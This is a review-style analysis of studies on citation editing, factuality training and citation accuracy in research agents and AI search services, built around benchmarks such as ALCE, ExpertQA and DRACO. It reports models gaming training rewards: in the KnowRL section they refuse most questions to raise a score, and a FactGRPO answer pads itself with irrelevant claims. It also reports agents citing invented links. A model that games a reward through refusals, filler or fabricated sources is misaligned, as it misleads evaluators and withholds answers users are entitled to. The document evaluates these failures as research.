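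Gains from editing vary even among general questions. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same research group, tested RARR and FIDES, a method very similar to ARE, on several general question sets. For GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 on Natural Questions, Mintaka and WebQSP (questions about facts in a database), editing changed recall by −0.002 to 0.018 with FIDES and by −0.001 to 0.099 with RARR. ARE's gain of 0.008 on ExpertQA and RARR's gain of 0.035 both fall within these ranges, so the evidence that editing helps less on specialist questions is weak.

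Editing remains unpredictable in newer systems. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that writes research reports and an editor that revises them using excerpts from sources the agent has already found. In a report on online learning, the editor corrected a table that described a study as covering 3,348 participants in the "Arab Region". The study actually covered 280 students and 50 faculty members in Jordan. In a report on universal basic income, editing made the sections clearer but weakened the attribution of the figures, and the report's overall score fell by 1.25 points.

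### Whether ARE's lead shrinks

Yan and colleagues may also have meant that ARE's lead over the other methods was smaller on ExpertQA, which is true for some scores but not others. The table gives ARE's lead over the best other method in points. The first two rows average the results of all four language models before comparing methods.

| Score | Natural Questions | Mintaka | StrategyQA | ExpertQA |
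|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution precision combined with preservation | 68 | 71 | 52 | 43 |
| Attribution recall combined with preservation | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall before editing, GPT-3.5 only | 4.6 | not given | 8.3 | 9.9 |

Only ARE's precision-based lead shrinks. It falls by 25 points between Natural Questions and ExpertQA, almost entirely because ARE's own combined score drops from 0.81 to 0.57. The best other method scores only 0.12 on Natural Questions and 0.14 on ExpertQA. With the other methods so close to zero, the lead mostly reflects ARE's own score and is a poor measure of how the methods compare.

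Those scores are low largely because the precision score penalises the way the other methods group their evidence. When Yan and colleagues regrouped RARR's evidence by clause, its combined score rose from 0.109 to 0.766 on Natural Questions and from 0.144 to 0.571 on ExpertQA. ARE led this version by only 6.0 points on Natural Questions, 0.9 on StrategyQA and 2.2 on ExpertQA.

ARE's recall-based lead over other methods was slightly larger overall on ExpertQA's specialist questions than on Natural Questions. It grew for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, but fell from 16.4 points to 7.5 for Llama 2. Measured before editing, ARE's lead more than doubled from Natural Questions to ExpertQA.

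Some of the published results also look like copying errors. EFEC's five scores with Llama 2 are identical on Natural Questions and ExpertQA, and RARR's five scores on Natural Questions with Llama 3 are the same as its scores on Mintaka with GPT-3.5. All five scores are very unlikely to match by chance. The paper also gives CCVER an average precision-based score of 0.221 on ExpertQA for the two OpenAI models, although the individual scores are 0.132 and 0.117. The averages in the table above use the individual scores, so this last error doesn't affect them.

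The tests with parts of ARE removed give a better idea of what helps on specialist questions. The next table shows how many points of recall ARE lost without each part when GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. The Natural Questions figures use the final recall of 0.670.

| Part removed | Natural Questions | Mintaka | StrategyQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into atomic facts | 21.9 | 23.9 | 23.8 | 24.4 |
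| Searching again after irrelevant evidence | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Editing | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Splitting the answer into atomic facts helped about equally on every dataset. On ExpertQA, it more than doubled recall, from 0.168 to 0.412. This suggests that specialist claims are not too complicated to split usefully, although the splitter failed on the answer about addiction.

Searching again helped least on ExpertQA. Malaviya and colleagues argue that the web often has no page supporting a specialist claim, in which case rewording the search won't find one. But the second search was hardly more useful on StrategyQA. It may work best for claims that name a person or thing a fuller description can identify, such as Tom Brady, rather than for claims about, say, how to treat addiction.

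Without the clauses, ARE's recall on ExpertQA rose slightly, to 0.425, but preservation fell from 0.917 to 0.561 because the system could no longer put the edited facts back in the right places.

### Length, subject and type of question

Yan and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller improvements on ExpertQA. The questions often need expert knowledge that general sources lack, and the answers are on average more than 20 tokens longer than those in the other sets. Yan and colleagues don't report the average length for each set or separate scores for short and long answers. Because the specialist set also has the longest answers, comparing averages can't show how much each factor contributes.

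Twenty tokens is only about 15 words, which seems too little to explain a 26-point difference in recall. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, factual precision fell by 2.3 points when the requested length rose from 100 to 200 words. At that rate, 15 extra words would lower precision by less than half a point. Factual precision is not the same as attribution, and some answers may be much longer than the average, but the effect of length would have to be many times stronger here to account for the difference.

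Answer length could better explain the smaller gains from editing. If the general answers in this comparison were about as long as those in the original RARR tests (18 to 29 words), 15 more words would make the ExpertQA answers roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. Repairing one sentence would then raise the average score 34% to 45% less than in a general answer. RARR's gain was 38% smaller on ExpertQA than on Natural Questions, so length alone could explain the difference if RARR repaired the same number of sentences per answer. ARE's gain was 64% smaller, more than length alone would explain under these assumptions.

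The questions also differ in type. Most Natural Questions items in these tests ask for a fact, while many in ExpertQA describe hypothetical situations. Malaviya and colleagues classed 251 as requests for advice. One ExpertQA question asks what an architect should consider before reusing the foundation of a demolished building. A good answer would contain recommendations and inferences, which are hard to attribute in any subject. RARR's failure on ELI5 and the low scores on StrategyQA suggest that the type of question could matter as much as specialist knowledge.

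The same difficulty affects other comparisons across datasets. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested whether models would cite a passage whose only connection to a claim was four words the researchers had pasted into the passage. The baseline model made these bad citations for 9% to 15% of cited sentences in three sets based on Wikipedia, but for only 3% in RAGTruth, which uses web text and has the longest answers. The paper concludes that four datasets are too few to tell whether the type of source or the length of the answer caused the difference.

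The automatic judge could also explain the smaller gains on specialist questions. Every attribution score in the ARE comparison comes from the entailment model from *TRUE*, and if that model misses more support in specialist answers, the measured gains for them will be smaller. RARR's true gains on Natural Questions and ExpertQA would be equal if the judge were 1.6 times as sensitive to changes in support on Natural Questions as on ExpertQA. For ARE, the ratio would need to be about 2.8. Differences of this size are plausible, given how much worse other judges do on ExpertQA than on general questions.

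Gao, Dai and colleagues collected human ratings on their general datasets, and the automatic scores correlated well with them on Natural Questions (0.74). On the dialogue answers, however, RARR's gain was 10.6 points when scored by the automatic judge and 15.1 when scored by the human raters. Yan and colleagues report no human ratings of attribution, so nobody has checked whether the gains on ExpertQA are small because of the answers or because of the judge.

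A better test would ask for both short and long answers to general and specialist questions of the same type, such as requests for advice. Specialists would judge a sample of answers from each group before and after editing. If gains fell with length for both general and specialist questions, dilution would be the likely cause. If gains were lower only for specialist questions, even in short answers, missing or hard-to-find evidence would be a better explanation.

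## Citation, correction and training methods under common tests

RARR and ARE search for sources and edit an answer after a model has written it. Other methods correct answers using feedback from another program, or train a model to cite better or be more factual. Few tests of these methods use specialist questions, but several compare different kinds of general question. These comparisons show how much scores and gains can vary even when the questions don't require specialist knowledge.

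### Citation scores on ALCE

In ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model receives a question and some retrieved passages and writes a long answer with citations. Citation F1 combines the share of sentences supported by the passages they cite with the share of citations that contribute to that support. Both shares are computed using an entailment model.

ALCE's question sets include ASQA and ELI5. ASQA contains factual questions that call for long answers, with passages from Wikipedia. ELI5 contains how and why questions from Reddit, with passages from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles scores for earlier systems and adds its own. Self-RAG is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to retrieve passages and criticise its own output. The systems in the last three rows use the same small model, Mistral-Orca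 7B.

| System | ASQA | ELI5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.1 | 50.5 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4 | 71.9 | 46.9 | 25.0 |
| Self-RAG | 67.3 | 27.6 | 39.7 |
| Mistral-Orca, prompted with examples | 55.6 | 43.3 | 12.3 |
| Mistral-Orca, trained with CaLF | 81.5 | 73.1 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-Orca, trained with FineRef | 84.9 | 76.3 | 8.6 |

Every system scored lower on ELI5, although neither set needs specialist knowledge. ChatGPT's drop is nearly as large as the 26-point fall in ARE's recall between Natural Questions and ExpertQA. The two scores measure different things, but a drop of this size can clearly occur between two sets of general questions. The question type and the document collection both differ between the sets, so these figures can't show whether explanations are harder to cite or the Common Crawl passages are less useful.

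The two training methods narrowed the gap. CaLF repeatedly trains a model on whichever of its own answers pass an automatic check for support. FineRef trains the model to write an answer, label each citation as correct, mismatched or irrelevant, and then correct the answer. A mismatched citation doesn't support its sentence, while an irrelevant one supports the sentence but has nothing to do with the question. On ASQA, correction raised the answers' citation F1 from 77.4 to 84.7.

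FineRef beat prompting by 29.3 points on ASQA and 33.0 on ELI5, so its gain was no smaller on ELI5, the harder set. Its lead over CaLF was similar on both, at 3.4 and 3.2 points, but is uncertain because CaLF's scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.2 points across three training runs.

Both methods train against a model that checks whether sources support the claims, and another such model produces the final score. The checker Peng and colleagues used differs from ALCE's scorer in design and training data, but the two could still share a bias. If both models give higher scores to claims that reuse the source's wording, as the judges in Godbole and Jia's tests did, training could raise the score more than it improves support. Some of the improvement is probably real, because FineRef's answers also matched the reference answers better than CaLF's did, by 1.4 points on ASQA and 3.0 on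 ELI5.

Models trained on one set and tested on the other did better going from ELI5 to ASQA than the reverse. The FineRef model trained on ELI5 scored 81.3 on ASQA, only 3.6 points below the model trained on ASQA itself. The model trained on ASQA scored 59.1 on ELI5, 17.2 points below the model trained there, and kept only about half of the gain over prompting. CaLF lost 2.0 and 15.8 points in the same two tests. A method tuned on encyclopedia questions may therefore lose much of its benefit on questions that require explanations, as many specialist questions do.

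### Citing while writing or afterwards

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that cite as they write with systems that add citations to a finished draft. Nearly all the systems used Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers adapted four datasets to suit both approaches: ALCE, LongBench-Cite (questions about long documents), REASONS (choosing the right paper to cite for a scientific sentence) and FEVER (single factual claims).

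The table gives citation correctness, which is the harmonic mean of the share of the system's citations that were right and the share of the reference citations that it found. The simple methods retrieve evidence once. Of the two advanced methods, the one that cites while writing reasons step by step, and the one that cites afterwards retrieves and verifies repeatedly.

| Dataset | Simple, while writing | Simple, afterwards | Advanced, while writing | Advanced, afterwards |
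|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| LongBench-Cite | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| REASONS | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| FEVER | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Adding citations after writing the answer did better on ALCE, while citing during writing did as well or better on the other three datasets. On the one scientific dataset, the timing made almost no difference.

For high-stakes work, Saxena and colleagues nevertheless recommend adding citations after the answer is written, largely because methods that do this had higher "coverage", which they define as the proportion of reference citations that appear in the response. They define citation recall in almost the same way, yet the two scores are often far apart. On REASONS, a model that cited as it wrote, without retrieval, had a recall of 0.02 and a coverage of 0.95. It is unclear what coverage measures, so it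 is a poor basis for choosing a method.

Their human evaluation also favoured citing afterwards. Two annotators from a university library judged that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of the others. But not every method was run on every dataset, so the two averages cover different mixtures of tasks. The 78% average also includes a method with an implausible automatic score. Without retrieval, it scored 0.88 for correctness with perfect precision on ALCE, but only 0.04 for correctness on LongBench-Cite.

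Retrieval usually mattered more than when systems added citations. For systems that cited while writing, adding simple retrieval raised correctness from 0.27 to 0.77 on FEVER, from 0.02 to 0.28 on the scientific sentences in REASONS, and from 0.10 to 0.17 on the long-document questions in LongBench-Cite, the smallest of the three gains.

*FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides a more specialised test of timing, in finance. Annotators, most with experience in the finance industry, wrote 1,008 questions about pairs of companies' quarterly reports. The questions require calculations such as comparing profit margins or debt ratios. The model receives about 40 paragraphs from the reports, so it doesn't have to search. For each clause of its answer, it cites paragraphs, writes Python code for any calculation and picks relevant concepts from a list.

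Citing while writing was not consistently better or worse than citing afterwards. On the test questions, GPT-4o's citation F1 was 55.2 when it cited while writing and 56.5 when it cited afterwards, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.9 while writing and 52.9 afterwards. However, GPT-4o's code ran successfully 27% of the time when the model wrote it along with the answer and 9% when it had to reconstruct a calculation from a finished answer.

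These scores are low even though the prompt already contained the evidence. GPT-4o cited 76% of the paragraphs the annotators had chosen, but only 51% of the paragraphs it cited were among those the annotators chose. Some of the extra citations may still support the claim, since the 51% figure measures agreement with the annotators. The annotators' answers average only 52 words, so length is unlikely to be the main difficulty.

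### Correcting finished answers

Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, present a method that corrects a finished answer in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone.
2. The system retrieves three Google results for each fact.
3. A language model estimates which results support or contradict which facts, and which results agree with each other. The system combines these estimates into a probability that each fact is true. It labels a fact true above 0.5, false below 0.5 and unverified at exactly 0.5.
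4. A language model rewrites the answer, using a list of the false and unverified facts and the evidence about them. The system keeps the new version only if its factual precision is higher, and can then repeat the process.

The researchers tested it on three sets of answers. One contains 183 of ChatGPT's biographies. VELI5 uses questions from ELI5, and about half of its answers are popular replies from Reddit, while the rest are answers that a model deliberately wrote with errors. The third set contains Llama 3.3 70B's answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask historians. The results are relative gains in factual precision:

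Relative gain = 2 × (after − before) / (after + before)

| Model used | Biographies | VELI5 | History questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The average gain was larger on biographies than on explanations, as the general pattern would predict, but Granite gained more on explanations. The same absolute improvement also counts as a larger relative gain when the starting score is lower. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 is a relative gain of 0.33, while a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 is a gain of 0.25.

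The history questions, probably the most demanding of the three sets, showed almost no gain. The original answers already had an average factual precision above 89%, so there was little to correct. A small gain on difficult questions therefore does not always mean that a method has failed.

The same language model and checking procedure also both guided and scored each correction. Since the system keeps only versions that improve this score, some of the measured gain could come from fitting the checker's mistakes.

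As a baseline, the models also corrected the answers without outside evidence. Their average relative gain was 0.27 on VELI5 but only 0.05 on biographies. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen similar Reddit discussions in training. The biographies include many obscure people, about whom models have learned less. Many specialist claims are also obscure, so correcting them may depend more on finding good evidence.

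Corrections can also remove true statements. In a human review of 30 VELI5 answers, FactCorrector corrected 67% of the false facts but failed to preserve 28% of the true ones. The answers averaged 2.3 false facts and 4.4 true ones, so correcting an answer fixed about 1.6 errors on average and lost about 1.2 true facts, a loss that factual precision doesn't penalise.

In another test, the researchers gave the system 100 true claims with both supporting and conflicting evidence. A separate model judged that the "corrected" version kept the original meaning for 87% of claims with Mixtral, but only 60% with Llama. Specialist sources often conflict, so the risk of changing the meaning of a true claim could be greater in medicine or law than in biographies.

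### Where the feedback comes from

A model can also criticise and revise its own answer without another checker. Long and colleagues tested this over several rounds on their financial questions. The table compares no revision, revision with the model's own feedback, and revision with another model's feedback. The last column measures how well the numbers in an answer match those in the reference answer.

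| Model answering | Source of feedback | Citation F1 | Number F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 35.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | 32.6 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fino1 8B, trained on financial data | 37.2 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 15.1 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Itself | 10.0 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B | 17.0 | 22.9 |

Both models got worse with their own feedback and better with another model's. A third model, with 1 billion parameters, did not benefit from the 70-billion-parameter model's feedback. The paper's tables give different starting scores for that model, but its numerical accuracy fell from either one. Self-feedback changed both of GPT-4o's scores by half a point or less on the test questions. Its code ran successfully slightly more often, probably because the revision process executed the code and showed the model the results, which is a form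 of outside feedback.

The Fino1 result suggests that training in the subject makes feedback more useful, since Fino1 is the same size as the model it helped. But Fino1's training also targeted reasoning, and Long and colleagues did not compare it with a general reasoning model of that size. The gains were also small, at two to four points, so repeated runs would help confirm them.

Editing has had mixed effects on much longer texts. In LongCat's system, separate agents research and write the sections, one editor reads the full draft and decides what to change, and others revise individual sections. In the two cases described earlier, the editor corrected the details of a study in one research report and weakened the attribution of figures in another. Its average results are also uneven. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives scores on two benchmarks for an editor that also sees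 source excerpts and is told to check facts.

| Version | DeepResearchBench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 55.9 | 85.9 |
| One round of editing | 55.2 | 85.2 |
| Two rounds | 55.7 | 86.9 |
| Three rounds | 58.4 | 86.0 |

One round lowered both scores slightly. Three rounds raised the first score by 2.5 points and left the second almost unchanged. Both benchmarks assess the content and presentation of the whole report, so the scores don't show whether the citations improved.

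Planning made a bigger difference than editing. In a separate test with the standard editor, removing the editor lowered the two scores by 0.1 and 1.1 points, while simplifying the planning stage lowered them by 4.0 and 4.7. Similarly, in ARE's results on ExpertQA, finding evidence contributed far more than changing the text.

### Training models to be more factual

If training made the first draft more accurate, later correction would matter less. Amatya and colleagues tested five methods that aim to do this. FLAME and FactAlign train a model on answers that an automatic checker has already scored. KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH reward or penalise answers as the model produces them during training. Amatya and colleagues use the name FactGRPO for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

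They first tried to reproduce each method in its original setting, and none reproduced in full:

- FLAME improved factual precision on biographies by 2.6 points over standard training, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. The original paper also reported no loss of helpfulness, but the reproduction found a substantial one.
- FactAlign's published model did improve on its starting point, by 2.7 points of F1@K. A version that the researchers trained themselves, without part of the original data, got 2.6 points worse.
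- FactGRPO raised precision on biographies from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the original paper reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. The reproduction used only about 11% of the original training steps.
- FAITH gained 0.3 points on average instead of 1.2.

KnowRL's published model reproduced its reported gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but the gain was misleading. Its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the score leaves out questions the model declines to answer, and the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500 questions.

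KnowRL's reward shows how this can happen. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong answer loses 1 and a refusal earns 1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is:

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

This is less than the 1 point for refusing whenever *p* is below 2/3, so a model trained this way would earn more by refusing any question it would get wrong more than a third of the time. The reward is one of several terms. The training run that followed the paper's full recipe did not collapse into refusals, but four other runs did.

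Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of general requests for information. The table gives factual precision before and after they removed claims that didn't address the request.

| Method | Biographies | Relevant claims only | Alpaca-Fact | Relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
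| No extra training | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant, and both appeared only after the relevance filter was applied. FAITH had higher precision on biographies, but its answers were typically about three words long and averaged 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO raised F1@K on biographies by 0.017.

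This is weak evidence against the methods. The model was small, each method had one training run, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. Several methods also had much less training than in the original papers. All the test questions were general, so the results can't show whether factuality training works worse in specialist subjects. The results are more informative about long answers and the scores used to judge them.

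### Irrelevant claims and the choice of K

Ordinary factual precision gives credit for any supported claim, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Among the methods that wrote long answers, the relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the model's training reward.

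Irrelevant claims probably account for only part of these drops, because the filter also removed claims that did answer the request. A language model decided which claims were relevant, and Amatya and colleagues checked a sample of its decisions. Where the two reviewers agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones.

Long answers have more room for this kind of filler, which can hide a lack of knowledge about the subject. Textbook background around a doubtful recommendation could do the same in an answer to a specialist question.

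Another problem with F1@K was that *K* depended on which models were compared, because it is usually a median across all the models' answers. For biographies, *K* was 5 when the comparison included five versions of FAITH, which gave very short answers, and 29 when the researchers scored a single model alone. Raising *K* from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's score on the same biographies from 0.442 to 0.331.

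That change is more than six times as large as FactGRPO's gain of 0.017. The gain also depended on *K*, which the researchers had fixed at 20. Adding the final FactGRPO model to the comparison would have moved the median to 23, and at *K* = 23 the gain was no longer statistically significant.

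## Citations in deployed research and answer services

Many of the tests above used small models or a fixed set of documents, whereas commercial services search the live web. The longest cited answers are the reports that research agents write. A citation in such a report can fail because the linked page doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim, or supports it but is a poor source, such as a forum post about a drug's side effects. Most published scores cover only some of these failures, which partly explains why the same products do well on some tests and badly on others.

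### Links to pages that don't exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web addresses in AI systems' citations work. They requested each page and, if it failed to load, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy, since a saved copy would show that the link once led to a real page.

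The study started with reports that ten systems had written in 2025 for DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions. The table shows six of these systems.

| System | Links | Dead | Once real | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
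| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than models with a simple search tool (10.7% vs. 4.8%). But the study covered only two agents, and nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's. Google's agent invented links almost three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, while OpenAI's agent invented them less often than any of the four OpenAI models with search. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect how it works.

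The split between invented and vanished pages is approximate because the archive doesn't save every page. A real page that it missed counts as invented, which makes the figures for invented links too high, although the paper describes them as lower bounds.

Rao and colleagues also gave ExpertQA's questions to three models with search tools and collected 168,021 links, of which 8.2% were dead. The next table gives the share of dead links in some of the fields.

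| Field | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.7% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Classical studies | 13.8% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 11.1% |
| Medicine | 7.1% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Psychology | 8.6% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| History | 10.1% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| Economics | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Engineering | 7.2% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 6.1% |
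| Business | 6.6% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The paper describes medicine as a problem for all three models, but GPT-5.1's rate in medicine is below its 8.5% average across all fields. Medicine's high overall rate comes mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Law is not among the ten worst fields or the five best, so its overall rate is between 6.2% and 8.3%.

The differences in these rates between fields probably have more to do with how long web pages last than with how often models invent sources. The rates include every dead link, whatever the cause, and the researchers took the links from the lists of pages that each search tool returned, not from the text of the answers. Those lists mostly contain pages that existed when the search tool last visited them.

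Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, a short program that a model can call to check its citations for dead links. On 435 ExpertQA questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The true rates after correction are probably somewhat higher. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because websites block automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of unclassified links from the earlier test in a full browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, roughly 1% to 3% of the corrected links would still be dead. The paper's breakdown for GPT-5.1 also lists 1.8% of links as probably invented, which conflicts with a total of 0.6% unless the breakdown includes links the model later replaced.

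How well urlhealth works also depends on the model using it. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, ran the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had just flagged as dead, and 7.5% of its final links didn't work. Even a model that uses urlhealth well could replace a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim, because the tool doesn't check what a page contains.

### Pages that don't support the claim

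*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also has its own citation score. Specialists in 22 fields proposed its questions, half in Chinese and half in English. To score a report, a language model lists each statement that has a citation, merges duplicates, and decides whether the text of the cited page supports each statement. Citation accuracy is the share of these statements that the cited pages support.

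The table gives the results for four research agents in the first half of 2025. The last column is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Supported statements per report | Unsupported statements per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 25 |
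| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 12 |

Gemini's and Grok's agents had similar accuracy, but a reader would find about 25 unsupported citations in Gemini's report and two in Grok's. Gemini's report would also give the reader nearly 14 times as many supported statements. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* recommends giving a report's length alongside such counts because longer reports have room for more citations.

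The benchmark's results range more widely than the 78% to 94% in Rao and colleagues' summary. Among the 12 models with search tools that Du and colleagues also tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 94%, while three Perplexity models scored below 78%, including one at 39%.

Dead links could make citation accuracy look too high. Rao and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring assumes the cited pages exist. If 18.5% of the citations in Gemini's reports were already dead when Du and colleagues scored them, and the scoring left those out, only about 66% of all its citations would have led to a page that supported the claim (0.815 × 0.814). If the scoring counted dead links as unsupported, the 81.4% accuracy figure would already reflect them.

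Citation accuracy also leaves out every statement that has no citation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested AI-Q, an open research system from Nvidia, on the benchmark's 50 English questions. Its citation precision was 88%, but its citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that had adequate support, was only 65%. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four AI search services, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, in which citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences. That figure is a share of sentences, so it is more comparable to AI-Q's recall than to its precision.

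A system can do reasonably well on factuality and still give readers almost no way to check its claims. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open systems on the English questions. Tongyi Deep Research scored 55 for factuality, the second-highest result, but only 1 for citations because it rarely tied a claim to a source. A reader would have to research each claim separately or use an agent such as DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built to check claims against the wider literature.

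### Why DRACO gives lower scores

The best system on *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, scored 64.6% for citation quality and 67.9% for factual accuracy. These percentages measure something different from citation accuracy, although they appear to show much worse performance.

Specialists wrote about 39 criteria for each of 100 research tasks. About half are facts the report should state correctly, and about five concern citations, mainly whether the report cites the right primary documents. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. A language model checks whether the report meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria the report meets divided by the total of all the positive weights, with a minimum of zero.

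Suppose the specialists want a report to cite five equally weighted primary documents, and it cites three of them along with seven news articles. If all ten sources support the claims they're cited for, the report's citation accuracy is 100%, but it meets only 60% of the DRACO criteria. Nearly all the factual criteria specify facts to include, so a report loses the same credit for omitting a fact as for getting it wrong. A factual accuracy score of 67.9% therefore doesn't mean that 32% of the report's statements were false.

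Three products appear in both benchmarks, although in different versions.

| Product | Citation accuracy, DeepResearch Bench | Citation quality, DRACO |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 64.6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 51.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 45.8% |

The products rank in the same order on both tests, but each scores 26 to 32 points lower on DRACO. The order can differ on other tests. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), OpenAI's agent covered more of the required material than Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research.

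DRACO's scores are also low partly by design. Perplexity drew the tasks from questions its users asked in September and October 2025, choosing ones where the users seemed unhappy with the answers. When Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on a task, the specialist had to revise the criteria, which happened for about 45% of tasks. Both steps should make the test harder for Perplexity, which still came first. But Perplexity knows these kinds of questions better than its competitors do, so an independent test would be more convincing.

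### Penalties and scores in specialist fields

DRACO's penalties are heaviest in medicine, from −50 for harmful clinical guidance to −500 for a dangerous recommendation. Penalties in other fields usually range from −10 to −25. For example, a report that earned 160 of 200 possible points on a medical task would score 80%. One piece of harmful guidance would reduce that to 55%, and one dangerous recommendation would reduce it to zero.

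However, heavy penalties didn't produce low scores. The table gives the highest score any system achieved in each of seven fields. Each score covers facts, analysis, presentation and citations together.

| Field | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Law | 90.2% |
| Academic research | 82.8% |
| Medicine | 80.5% |
| Finance | 71.0% |
| General knowledge | 70.8% |
| Technology | 66.6% |
| Shopping | 64.7% |

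Scores were higher in law and medicine than in general knowledge and shopping. Each field has different tasks and criteria, and with 100 tasks across ten fields, a few tasks can change a field's average, so the scores don't show that legal questions are easier. Some tasks also have a clear official source. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a page that tracks results on the benchmark, gives the example of a question about who qualifies as an independent director under NASDAQ's rules. Another task asks for a comparison of large industrial farms, including grain farms in Ukraine, soy plantations in Brazil and Saudi-funded farms in Arizona and California, which requires evidence from many places. If most of the law tasks are like the NASDAQ question, the high scores in law are less surprising.

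### Poor sources

Few of these tests measure source quality directly. DRACO does so in part, by giving credit for primary documents, but its citation score doesn't distinguish a weak source from a missing one. DeepResearch Bench gives a forum post the same credit as a court decision if each supports the statement it is cited for.

The links that Rao and colleagues collected suggest that source quality varies widely between systems. They told the models to cite academic or scholarly sources, but 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for the other two models. Because these links came from the search results, some may not have appeared in GPT-5.1's answers. Reddit blocks large numbers of automated requests, so the researchers checked some Reddit links by hand and then counted them all as working. Excluding Reddit raises GPT-5.1's share of dead links from 8.5% to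 10.4%.

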